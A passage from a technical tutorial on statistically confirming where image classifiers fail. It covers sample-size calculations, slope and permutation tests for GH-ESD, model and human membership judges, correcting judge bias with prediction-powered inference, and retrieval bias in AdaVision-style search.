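where p₁ and p₂ are now the failure rates the developer wants to be able to tell apart. The value of z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 0.05, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. To tell a 20% failure rate from 10%, the developer needs 2.8² × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 196 examples in each group. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, which uses the average of the two rates in one of its terms, gives 199.

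Dividing the threshold of 0.05 by 60 to protect against false positives in 60 tests raises z_α to 3.34 and the sample to about 437 per group. Each test then requires a little more than twice as many examples as it would without the correction. Less crude corrections often need fewer examples.

The baseline failure rate for the formula can come from the exploration set, but the lift should not. A hypothesis that stood out in that set probably did so partly by luck, so its measured lift will tend to be too high. The smallest lift that the test should be able to detect is a better choice. If the null hypothesis includes a minimum lift d₀, the denominator becomes (p₁ − p₂ − d₀)². If the failure rate really rises from 10% to 20%, showing that the lift exceeds 5 points takes about 785 examples per group, four times as many as showing that it exceeds zero.

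Rare failures are much more expensive to confirm. Each row below shows what it takes to detect a doubling of the failure rate with 80% power:

| Failure rates | Per group at 0.05 | Per group at 0.05/60 | Expected errors in both groups at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 196 | 437 | 59 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | 962 | 65 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,315 | 5,160 | 69 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | 52,400 | 71 |

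The last column shows that confirming a doubling always takes roughly 60 to 70 errors, so if errors are ten times rarer, the developer needs about ten times as many photographs to find them. Medical researchers have the same problem. In an example in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, telling a 10% rate of repeat surgery from 5% takes 433 patients per group. A large increase from a low baseline can still be detected with few examples. Telling 11% from 1% takes only about 85 per group.

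Slice examples are often scarce, while comparison examples are plentiful. Adding comparison examples reduces the number of slice examples needed, but only up to a point. Telling a 20% failure rate in the slice from 10% in the comparison group takes 196 slice photographs when the groups are the same size, 149 with three comparison photographs for every slice photograph, and about 126 with an unlimited comparison group.

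A hypothesis that fails a test on a small sample is still undecided. Johnson and colleagues had between 15 and 40 images per slice and 100 in each comparison group. If the comparison group fails 12% of the time, a two-sided test at 0.05 has 80% power only when the slice's failure rate is at least about 37 points higher with 15 slice images, or 23 points higher with 40. Many real weaknesses would not reach significance with samples that small. Settling such a hypothesis takes a larger test on new examples.

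### GH-ESD: looking for a trend instead of a gap

The tests above need a yes-or-no decision about whether each photograph belongs to the slice. Zhang and colleagues at Apple avoid this with GH-ESD, first posted in December 2025 as SliceLens. It scores how well each example fits a failure hypothesis, then checks whether errors become more common as the score rises.

A language model generates hypotheses from general knowledge by reading a short description of the task and listing possible reasons for failure. It marks each one as specific enough to search for, like "bicycle at night", or as a broad attribute to explore, like "bicycle occlusion". The hypotheses based on the data start from the broad attributes. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, describes parts of sample images, focusing on one of these attributes. The language model extracts values from these descriptions,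 such as "by a car" or "by a person", merges duplicates and turns each value into a phrase like "bicycle obscured by a person".

To score an example, the vision-language model receives the image, the location of a region and the hypothesis, and has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the region matches. The method doesn't use the answer itself. It uses the logits, the raw numbers that the model assigns to each possible next word, and converts the two relevant ones into a score between 0 and 1:

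score = exp(logit of "yes") / [exp(logit of "yes") + exp(logit of "no")].

Zhang and colleagues designed the method mainly for object detectors, which mark the position of each object in an image, so it scores single objects instead of whole images. This matters when the detector misses one half-hidden face in a group photograph but finds all the others. For the hypothesis about partly hidden faces, Precision@10 was 0.80 when they scored single faces and 0.60 when they scored whole images. An ordinary classifier gives one label per image, so the method can treat the whole image as the region.

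The method accepts a hypothesis if the error rate rises steeply enough with the score. It needs at least five examples with scores above 0.5, which it groups into overlapping windows of scores. In each window it fits a straight line to the error rate as a function of the score, and the steepest upward slope from any window must be above 0.2. A slope of 0.2 means that the error rate rises by 2 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the score. In Zhang and colleagues' bicycle example, the method accepted "bicycle obscured by a person" because errors became more common as images fitted that description better. It rejected "bicycle at night" because errors became less common as images fitted it better.

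The idea is sensible because, if the membership judge often makes mistakes, the slice's failure rate mixes real members with false ones, whereas a trend can still be visible in the scores. In the first version of the paper, the slope rule's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 3.7% higher on average than that of a rule based on the slice's error rate. The slope rule was also less sensitive to the choice of cut-off.

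GH-ESD reached an average Precision@10 of 0.73 on Zhang and colleagues' own detection benchmark, against 0.63 for the best competing method. The first version of the paper had reported 0.31 for the best competitor, so the revision reduced the margin from 0.42 to 0.10. GH-ESD still has a clear lead, but Precision@10 doesn't measure how many of the accepted hypotheses are false.

### The missing false-positive rate

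The slope rule's weakness is that it takes the steepest of many slopes. Even if the score is unrelated to the errors, some windows will slope upwards by chance, and adding windows can raise the maximum slope but never lower it.

Suppose 100 examples have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the classifier fails 10% of the time whatever the score. A single line fitted through all 100 has a slope above 0.2 about 17% of the time. Splitting them into five separate windows of 20 raises the chance that at least one slope exceeds 0.2 to more than 90%. This is mainly because the windows are narrow, so two or three errors near the upper end of one produce a very steep line. Overlapping windows share examples, which makes a steep slope somewhere less likely to arise by chance than with the same number of separate windows, but the maximum slope is still biased upwards.

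Zhang and colleagues don't report the window size or a false-positive rate, so the rule's error rate is unknown. It must also vary between hypotheses, because the same cut-off of 0.2 applies whether a slice has 30 examples or 3,000.

One ablation, an experiment that changes one part of the method, partly addresses this concern. Zhang and colleagues replaced the slope with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores to measure whether examples with higher scores tend to have more errors. This gives one number per hypothesis, with no windows to choose from, and a p-value, so they could apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The two rules had almost identical F1 scores (0.77 and 0.78), and the correction changed little. This suggests that the accepted hypotheses on this benchmark are probably not just a result of how the windows were chosen.

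But the benchmark makes false positives less likely than usual. Experts looked at the errors of several models and defined 42 slices, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation, the task of outlining objects. Annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning examples to them. For every object outside these slices, Zhang and colleagues then replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer. This gives clean labels, but it also removes the scattered errors that create chance slopes in real data, so a hypothesis unrelated to any defined slice has almost no errors left to form a trend. The two rules may therefore not agree for an ordinary classifier.

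A permutation test would give the slope rule a known false-positive rate. The developer fixes the windows and calculates the steepest slope on the confirmation set. For each shuffle, the developer randomly reassigns the error marks among the examples, leaves the scores in place, and recalculates the steepest slope over all the same windows. The p-value comes from the same formula as before, with the steepest slope in place of the lift. The test accounts for picking the maximum because each shuffle's steepest slope is also the maximum over all the windows.

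The developer should shuffle the error marks only within each class, or the test may pick up differences between easy and hard classes. If several objects come from one photograph, their marks should move together, which is simplest when swapping them between photographs with the same number of objects. To reach a threshold of 0.05/60, the developer needs at least 1,199 shuffles, and 10,000 or more would give a steadier p-value. The shuffles take very little compute because neither the classifier nor the vision-language model has to run again.

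The developer could keep the cut-off of 0.2 as a minimum effect and also require a small permutation p-value. But for most classifiers, the rank correlation is simpler. It needs no windows, and it is less affected when scores cluster near 1, where a tiny difference in score can produce a very large slope. Neither statistic measures how many extra errors occur under the condition, so the report should still include the lift.

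## Deciding which examples fit the description

Before anyone can compare closed umbrellas with open ones, a membership judge has to decide which kind each photograph shows. Testing 60 failure hypotheses on 5,000 photographs takes 300,000 such decisions. People, models and short programs can all make them, but at very different costs and with different mistakes. Some of these mistakes can make a failure pattern appear where none exists.

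### Four kinds of judge

Human annotators can apply almost any description, but they are expensive. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, estimated that paying crowdworkers to sort 6,000 online comments by one description would cost $432. Annotators also disagree, so it helps to ask several. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, had three crowdworkers rate each text on a scale from "Certainly Yes" to "Certainly No" and averaged the answers. They warned the crowdworkers not to count praise for an airline's staff as praise for its breakfast, a mistake that both people and models tend to make.

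An executable rule, usually a few lines of code, takes almost no computation to run and always gives the same answer. It works for anything a computer can look up or calculate, such as the length of a text or the brightness of a photograph, but it works poorly when the description depends on meaning. When Yang and colleagues searched hotel reviews for the word "location", they found only 6% of the reviews that discussed the hotel's location. They then read 30% of those reviews and wrote a longer pattern with words like "walk" and "near", which found 65%. Developers still depend on such rules. In 20 popular projects on a platform for sharing model evaluations, nearly all the slices came from existing tags or simple code.

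Embedding similarity measures how close each example's embedding is to the description's. It takes little compute, is repeatable, and needs no new code for each hypothesis. But it only ranks the examples, so someone has to choose a cut-off, and it has the encoder's weaknesses, such as CLIP's trouble with negation. It is therefore better for finding candidates than for deciding which examples fit the description.

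The remaining option is to ask a language model, or a vision-language model for images, a yes/no question about each example. This works for most descriptions people can write down and costs a small fraction of what human labeling does. GH-ESD's scores come from such a question.

| Judge | Cost | Repeatability | Suitable descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $432 for 6,000 comments | Answers vary between people | Almost any, though some need experts |
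| Yes/no question to a model | $0.26 to $9.56 for the same comments | Good if the model and prompt stay fixed | Most descriptions in plain words |
| Embedding similarity | Very low | Exact for a fixed encoder and cut-off | Topics and objects, but not negation or counts |
| Executable rule | Almost none, apart from writing it | Exact | Recorded or computable properties |

### SemSlicer: sorting texts with a language model

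Yang and colleagues' tool, SemSlicer, turns a word or phrase such as "Muslim" into a question, "Is the text related to muslim?", which a person can edit. The tool can also add eight sample texts with answers. In the experiments, GPT-4 answered the samples, and a smaller open model, Flan-T5, then answered the question for every text in the dataset.

Yang and colleagues compared the results with existing labels for 26 slices from four datasets. The average F1 score was 63% with the question alone, 72% with samples answered by GPT-4 added, and 76% when a person also edited the question. Scores varied widely between slices. The question alone scored 96% on hotel reviews about price, but no version scored above 32% on comments that mention men.

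Some of these apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. Yang and colleagues reread 40 comments that the model had apparently flagged wrongly and concluded that 24 did belong to the slice. Annotators had missed indirect references, such as "scripture" in a comment about Christians. Current language models are much stronger than Flan-T5 and would probably score higher, but errors in the human labels would still affect their scores.

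The best automatic version sorted 6,000 comments in 13.5 minutes for about $1.70. Flan-T5 always gives the same answer to the same prompt if it picks the most likely word each time. Writing the prompt is less repeatable. When GPT-4 wrote it, the F1 score of a single slice varied by up to 14 points across five runs. A developer should save the final prompt and the exact version of the model, and reuse both.

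Developers may also need to rewrite the question once they see its results and work out what they meant to ask. One researcher asked SemSlicer for texts about gender, saw many that merely contained "he" or "she", and realised that the interesting cases involved power imbalances. Developers should do this rewording on exploration data.

With the human labels, seven of the 26 slices had significantly lower accuracy than their whole dataset. Using SemSlicer's slices instead identified all seven, plus one false positive. But for five of the seven, the accuracy gap was smaller than with the human labels. For comments that mention homosexuality, it was 5.7 points instead of 10.7.

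### How judge errors hide a lift

Random mistakes by a judge produce this kind of shrinkage. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 umbrella photographs show closed umbrellas. The classifier fails on 30% of these and 10% of the rest, a lift of 20 percentage points. The judge flags 80% of the closed umbrellas (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

The judge flags 800 closed umbrellas, but also 900 open ones. The classifier fails on 240 of the closed umbrellas and 90 of the open ones, so the failure rate among flagged photographs is 330/1,700, or 19.4%. The other 8,300 photographs include 200 closed umbrellas that the judge missed, and their failure rate is 870/8,300, or 10.5%. The judge's errors therefore reduce the measured lift from 20 points to about 9.

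In general, if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's,

apparent lift = true lift × (PPV + NPV − 1),

where PPV is the share of flagged examples that belong to the slice (here 47%) and NPV is the share of unflagged examples that don't (98%). The flagged group is the main problem. Although the judge is right about 90% of the open umbrellas, there are nine times as many of them as closed ones, so they make up more than half of what it flags. With a rarer slice this gets worse. If only 1% of the photographs showed closed umbrellas, the apparent lift would be 1.5 points.

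For rare slices, raising the judge's specificity therefore helps more than raising its sensitivity. In the original example, raising specificity from 90% to 99% increases the apparent lift to 17.5 points, whereas perfect sensitivity increases it only to 10.5. A simple way to raise specificity is to have people check only the photographs the judge flags. Here they would check 1,700 photographs instead of 10,000, or just a random sample of the 1,700. The judge may still find mainly the obvious cases, which may also be the easiest for the classifier.

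Mistakes of this kind don't create false findings, because if the true lift is zero, mixing the groups leaves it at zero. But they reduce power. Detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 10% takes about 59 examples per group, while detecting one between 19.4% and 10.5% takes about 246.

### How judge errors create a lift

The judge's mistakes do much more harm when they fall on the same examples as the classifier's. Suppose the classifier fails on 10% of umbrellas whether they are open or closed, so there is no difference to find. The judge still has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity overall, and still wrongly flags 900 open umbrellas, but now half of those 900 are photographs that the classifier also got wrong, perhaps because they are blurred.

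The flagged group then contains 80 errors on closed umbrellas and 450 on open ones, a failure rate of 530/1,700, or 31.2%. The failure rate among the unflagged photographs is 470/8,300, or 5.7%. The lift is 25.5 points, and the z-test from the umbrella experiment gives z = 32, even though there is no real effect. Even a mild overlap produces a false lift: if the judge wrongly flags 20% of the open umbrellas that the classifier missed and 9% of those it got right, the apparent lift is 6.4 points and z is 8.

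*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that whenever a study uses model labels as data, the labelling errors must be unrelated to the other variables in the analysis. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds that ignoring such errors can lead to wrong conclusions even when accuracy and agreement are high. Overall accuracy can't reveal the problem, because the judges in the two umbrella examples have the same sensitivity and specificity.

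*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors tend to coincide, most of all among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Using more judges therefore adds less information than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, so the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Switching to another type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of one cheaper model built for grading.

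These studies compared judges only with each other, so the size of the overlap between a judge and the classifier it helps to test is unknown. The risk is probably greatest when both use the same image encoder. A developer can reduce it by choosing a judge from a different model family. It also helps to check the judge separately on examples the classifier got right and examples it got wrong.

### D5: model judgements against human ones

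The best-documented early loop that uses a model as judge is D5, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2023. It looks for differences between two collections of text. If one collection contains a classifier's errors and the other contains the cases it classified correctly, a property more common among the errors is a failure pattern.

D5 divides each collection into an exploration half and a validation half. GPT-3 reads samples from the exploration half, along with a sentence about the user's goal, until it has produced 60 hypotheses. Flan-T5, which Zhong and colleagues had trained to imitate crowdworkers' answers, then judges whether each text satisfies each hypothesis. For each hypothesis, D5 subtracts one collection's average score from the other's, and keeps the hypothesis if a t-test on the exploration half gives a p-value below 0.001. It then repeats the process with the collections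 swapped.

To measure the contribution of each part, Zhong and colleagues built 300 artificial problems with known answers. GPT-4 had replaced GPT-3 as the proposer in the best version. These are the shares of problems on which D5's answer matched the planted difference:

| Proposer | With validator | Without validator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told the goal | 27% | 8% |
| GPT-4, not told the goal | 15% | 5% |
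| GPT-3, told the goal | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-3, not told the goal | 2% | 1% |

"With validator" means that D5 returned the hypothesis with the highest score, and "without" means that it picked one at random. The validator ranked hypotheses well, but the experiment doesn't show how many of those that pass the 0.001 threshold are true.

Zhong and colleagues then ran D5 on 675 real problems, from airline reviews to model errors, and got 3,296 findings. With about 80,000 hypotheses tested, chance would explain only about 80 of these. The rest reflect either real differences or bias in the judge, and telling them apart requires human labels. These were expensive, so Zhong and colleagues picked 21 findings and paid crowdworkers about $1,500 to judge fewer than 200 validation texts for each. The researchers kept 13 findings, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to hold the false discovery rate at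 10%.

Zhong and colleagues chose the 21 partly because those seemed likely to reach a small p-value, so the 13 out of 21 is not an estimate of how many of the 3,296 were true. The 10% also applies only to those 21.

One of the 13 was an error pattern involving two models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Informal language was more common in texts that only the second model got right than in texts that only the first got right. The difference was 0.24 (p ≈ 10⁻³⁵) when the validator judged the texts and 0.08 (p = 0.002) when crowdworkers did. These p-values imply standard errors of only about 0.02 and 0.03, so chance can't explain most of the gap between the two estimates. The validator's estimate had the right direction but was three times as large as the crowdworkers'. Its estimates were also too high for the other four findings that Zhong and colleagues describe in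 detail, and its average across all five was 0.25, compared with 0.11 for the crowdworkers.

Across the 13 findings, the rank correlation between model-judged and human-judged differences was 71%. That is high enough to use the model's judgments to decide which hypotheses to check first, though the sample is small and includes only findings that had already passed the human test.

The tiny p-value shows only that *the judge's answers* differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain. Suppose a judge says "yes" to about 20% of texts, but 3 percentage points more often in one group because of a bias towards slang. With 100 texts per group, nobody would notice the difference. With 10,000 per group, the p-value is about one in ten million, because more data reduces random variation but not the judge's bias.

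### Correcting the judge with human labels

A developer can measure the judge's errors by having people label a random part of the data. If a judge with known sensitivity and specificity flags a certain share of examples, the true share is

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model judges and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

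Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced, subtracts the judge's average error instead:

true share ≈ judge's share on all examples + (human share − judge's share on labelled examples).

Both can correct the false lift in the example where the classifier made 1,000 errors and got 9,000 photographs right. The judge flags 53% of the errors as closed umbrellas and 13% of the correct cases. A developer draws 200 photographs at random from each group for people to label, and they find 20 closed umbrellas in each. The judge had flagged 106 of the labelled errors and 26 of the labelled correct cases. PPI then gives 53% + (20 − 106)/200 = 10% for the errors and 13% + (20 − 26)/200 = 10% for the correct cases. Closed umbrellas are equally common in both groups, so they don't raise the failure rate.

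| Estimated share of closed umbrellas | Among errors | Among correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 53% | 13% |
| Formula, one sensitivity and specificity for all | 61% | 4% |
| Formula, separate rates for each group | 10% | 10% |
| PPI, separate labels for each group | 10% | 10% |

As the second row shows, the correction makes the false lift larger if the developer uses the overall rates of 80% and 90% for both groups. The formula works only with each group's own rates, and the judge's specificity is 50% on the classifier's errors and 94% on the cases the classifier got right.

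Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data when comparing two language models on biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but a model judge rated it 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting the judge's estimate with error rates shared by both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to 53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++, a version of PPI that gives a weak judge less weight, correctly favored the first model but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. The judge was barely better than chance on one of the models, and no correction can add information missing from the judge's answers.

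### When the corrections are worth it

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's answers and the human ones. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

effective labels = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)],

where *n* is the number of human labels and *N* the total number of examples in the group. In the umbrella example, ρ² is 0.44 among the correct cases, so 200 human labels are worth about 350. Among the errors it is only 0.03, and 200 labels are worth 205. The human effort should therefore go mainly into the errors, where the judge is least useful and there are fewer photographs to label anyway.

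Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that with few labels PPI++ can be less precise than human labels alone, because it also requires estimating how good the judge is. For normally distributed data and n human labels, PPI++ is more precise only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.19 with 30 labels. In a test on safety judgements about AI agents, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reported that corrected intervals remained reliable despite a judge bias of about 13 points. The intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than with human labels alone, a reduction that would otherwise require roughly 40% to 55% more labels.

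Results on social science data are less encouraging. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses with labels from 18 language models, and even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of them. Most of these errors were missed effects. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) found that corrections helped on average across four text datasets but became unstable below 200 expert labels. Both studies estimated regression coefficients, which is harder than estimating a share,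 so a failure test may need fewer labels. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels per group.

Model scores need the correction even when they agree closely with human scores. In one of Arawjo's examples, six models scored 860 student essays on four topics. Their average score had "substantial agreement" with human raters (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The model scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). Correcting the model scores with PPI, using 30 human labels per topic, gave p = 0.31. In simulations with yes/no labels, the false-positive rate could be about 37% even with a kappa of 0.81.

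The choice of judge can also produce a desired result, even by accident. By trying different models and a few rewordings of the prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect. The developer should therefore choose the judge and its prompt before using the confirmation set, and not adjust the prompt on the photographs whose human labels will be used to correct for the judge's errors. Those photographs also have to be a random sample. If people label only the ones that look doubtful, simple PPI will measure the judge's bias on doubtful photographs instead of its bias on all of them.

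All these corrections assume that the human labels are right, and the 24 reclassified comments in the SemSlicer study show that they may not be. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) rechecks a random subset of the human labels with a more careful process, then applies a second correction. A single hypothesis often has an easier solution. The umbrella test needs only 400 photographs, so two people can judge all of them and settle their disagreements without seeing the classifier's output.

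## Testing on retrieved examples

The umbrella test needs 400 photographs, and the company's test set may not contain enough suitable ones. Only about five of its 5,000 umbrella photographs show a child with a compact umbrella in the rain. A web collection with billions of images could supply many more. But the search determines which photographs the developer sees, and some search methods make the model seem to perform badly on almost any group.

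### From a description to a set of photographs

A developer first uses CLIP to compute an embedding for every photograph in the collection and stores these in an index. To test a hypothesis, the developer embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a closed umbrella". The index returns the photographs with the highest cosine similarity,

similarity = (t · v) / (|t| × |v|),

where t is the embedding of the sentence and v that of the photograph. The membership judge removes photographs that don't fit the description, and the classifier labels the rest. Someone then marks each output as right or wrong. This takes some care because web photographs often show several objects. Gao and colleagues count a label as correct if it names any object in the picture.

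They searched LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion image-text pairs. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), researchers compiled it from the image links and alt text of archived web pages, and screened it so little that it included over a thousand images of child sexual abuse. Developers should use the cleaned version, ReLAION-5B.

The search works best when the description reads like a caption. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which the right image ranked first only a fifth as often for abstract queries as for caption-style ones. CLIP also does worse on things that rarely appear on the web. Gao and colleagues add that it struggles with complicated descriptions and LAION-5B may not suit medical or satellite images. They found no photographs for "a large banana sitting in the middle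 of an abandoned building", so testing that hypothesis would require generated images.

### AdaVision: searching towards failures

AdaVision, built by Gao and colleagues, starts with a plain search of this kind. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and the tool shows matching photographs with the model's output for each. The user marks some of them as passed, failed or off-topic, prioritizing failures.

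For the next round, the tool picks up to three of the on-topic images, each with probability proportional to

1 − y × s,

where y is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and s is the model's confidence between 0 and 1. A confident correct answer has a weight near 0 and a confident mistake a weight near 2. The tool averages the embeddings of the chosen images with random weights, then mixes the result with the embedding of the topic's name. The new query therefore lies somewhere between the words and the earlier failures. Two small classifiers, which the tool retrains after each round, move likely failures to the top of the results and likely off-topic images to the bottom. The user can skip images that the tool expects the model to get right.

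GPT-3 suggests further topics. It first answers prompts such as "List some unusual varieties of stop sign". The tool then puts the answers into a second prompt with earlier topics that had high failure rates, and the user decides which of the resulting suggestions to explore. In a user study, 24 of the 34 people who used the suggestions found them helpful.

That study had 40 participants with some training in machine learning. Sixteen tested an image classifier on bananas and brooms, 16 tested a commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested a model that writes captions. Each did two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes on different categories, one with the full tool and one with plain text search, in random order. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. With it, 28 of the 40 found at least one topic that reached the threshold of eight or ten failures,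 depending on the task, compared with 16 using plain search. One failure was that the classifier tended to label bananas on a kitchen countertop "microwave", even when no microwave was visible.

Gao and colleagues then compared 30 AdaVision topics with the Domino captions described earlier. For each one they used the topic's name or the caption to search LAION-5B again, left out images that AdaVision users had already seen, and labelled the first 50 that fitted. These are the average failure rates, leaving out Domino's unusable captions:

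| Classifier | AdaVision topics | Domino captions (two versions) | Class name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 28.5% | 7.3% and 8.6% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.9% | 20.4% and 25.5% | 15.7% |

Gao and colleagues summarize their results as showing that models fail two to three times as often on AdaVision's topics as on Domino's groups, although the ratio for ViT-H/14 is above three. AdaVision had the advantage of human guidance, and its topics were the five with the most failures in each category, whereas Domino ran automatically. But luck during the search can't explain the high failure rates, because the test images were new. The topics also exposed failures in ResNet-50, although users had only searched for failures of ViT-H/14.

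### Why the search overstates the failure rate

The failure rate among images that a user sees *during* an AdaVision session is much less informative. In a separate experiment, one of the researchers labelled 100 images from the adaptive search and 100 from plain search for each of 12 broad topics, such as "a photo of a lemon". The adaptive search found significantly more failures. Both searches used the same topics and models, so the extra failures came from the search method.

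Suppose a collection contains 10,000 photographs of closed umbrellas and the classifier misses 800 of them. That is 8%, the same as for open umbrellas, so the true lift is zero. But the classifier misses 300 of the 500 photographs in which the umbrella stands among walking sticks (60%), and 500 of the other 9,500 (about 5%).

A developer looks at 20 photographs of closed umbrellas and finds one or two errors, including an umbrella among walking sticks. The tool then looks for similar images. Of the next 80 photographs, 60 show umbrellas among walking sticks, with about 36 errors, and the other 20 add about one more. The developer has seen 100 photographs of closed umbrellas, all correctly described, and the classifier has missed about 39 of them, an apparent lift of 31 points.

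In general, if a search is w times as likely to return a given failure as a given success,

observed odds of failure = w × true odds of failure.

Here w is about 7. The developer can't divide by w to correct the result, because calculating w requires the true failure rate.

### Drawing a fresh sample

To avoid this bias, the developer stops searching and measures the failure rate on new photographs. The developer first freezes the description, including the rules for deciding borderline cases, then draws the photographs using the description alone, without mixing in any earlier failures. The developer also excludes photographs that came from the search, along with their near-copies. Someone then labels *every* photograph that fits the description, because labelling only the likely failures at the top of the screen would bring the bias back.

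In the example, 200 fresh photographs of closed umbrellas would contain about 16 errors, and so would 200 of open ones, so the hypothesis about closed umbrellas fails. But the search did lead to a narrower hypothesis, "closed umbrellas standing among walking sticks", which needs its own fresh sample. The effect is so large that 40 such photographs and 40 of other closed umbrellas would probably be enough to confirm it, even after correction for 60 tests.

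Removing the photographs already seen can make the estimated failure rate too low when the collection is small. Suppose the collection contains 500 closed umbrellas with 40 errors, and the search has already seen 100 of the photographs, including 30 of the errors. The remaining 400 have a failure rate of 2.5%, although the true rate is 8%. The developer can avoid this by setting aside a random part of the collection before the search starts and drawing the fresh sample from it.

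### Groups that fail only as found

Johnson and colleagues tested what happens when someone expands a group of errors to include other images that fit its description. For each student's hypothesis, CLIP ranked the images in the class by their similarity to it. The researchers looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, without knowing how often the model failed on them. They wrote rules for what matched each description. For "people feeding a giraffe", a person had to be visible, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food.

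Only 51% of the hypotheses passed this test, although the groups the students saw had high error rates. Hypotheses that closely fit the original images were no more likely to be correct. Among hypotheses from the two clustering algorithms, 60% of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct, compared with 61% overall. Gao and colleagues give a similar example from Domino. The description "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is clear, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

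Many descriptions fit the same 20 images. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the groups. If every photograph in a group shows a closed umbrella in a dim hallway, no one can tell from the group whether the closed umbrella, the hallway or the light matters. New photographs can show which one matters, because some will have closed umbrellas outdoors and others will have open umbrellas in hallways.

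### Ranking bias

A fresh sample retrieved by description still comes from the top of a CLIP ranking, which tends to favour clear, typical photographs. Johnson and colleagues also tried a contrastive ranking, which scores each image by how much better it fits the hypothesis than the class name. For "a giraffe with zebras", this should favour images with zebras over images with especially clear giraffes. In a trial with five hypotheses, 75% of the images from the contrastive ranking matched the description, compared with 48% from the ordinary one. The matching images from the contrastive ranking were also harder for the model, which recognised 30% of them, compared with 47% of those from the ordinary ranking.

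The choice had a large effect on the main results. These are the shares of hypotheses that passed the 20-point threshold:

| Ranking of slice images | Comparison group | All | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Images closest to the class name | 51% | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Ordinary | Whole class | 37% | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Contrastive | Whole class | 68% | 89% | 67% | 48% |

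The last two rows use the same comparison group, so changing the ranking nearly doubled the share of hypotheses that counted as correct. The contrastive ranking also yielded enough images to test 160 hypotheses instead of 136, which may explain a little of the difference. The order of the three sources stayed the same throughout. Retrieved samples therefore seem more reliable for comparing sources of hypotheses than for deciding whether a particular hypothesis is true.

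A developer can reduce ranking bias by sampling from further down the list. The developer could retrieve several thousand photographs and check them in random order until 200 fit the description, instead of labelling the first 200 matches. The comparison group should come from an equally deep search. The failure rate may also change with rank, which is worth checking. If the classifier misses 10% of the closest matches and 25% of those further down, neither rate alone describes the whole slice.

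### Duplicates, web photographs and training data

Images retrieved from the web often include duplicates. If one stock photograph appears 15 times among 200 results and the classifier misclassifies it, that photograph alone adds 7.5 percentage points to the failure rate. AdaVision removes a new image if its CLIP embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the embedding of any image already in the topic. A developer should choose such a threshold before seeing the classifier's results and apply it to both groups.

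Web photographs may also differ from those the classifier will process in use. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) describes a search of LAION for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The resulting collection looked very different from ImageNet, although both came from the web. A failure rate measured on web images therefore shouldn't be compared with a baseline from the company's test set.

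Repeating the test with images from another source helps show whether the failures are peculiar to the first source. Gao and colleagues collected 50 Google images for each of 30 AdaVision topics. ViT-H/14 failed on 23.3% of them, compared with 27.4% of new LAION-5B images for the same topics, so the weaknesses were not peculiar to LAION-5B. For the umbrella classifier, photographs from customers would be a better second source, even if there were only a few dozen.

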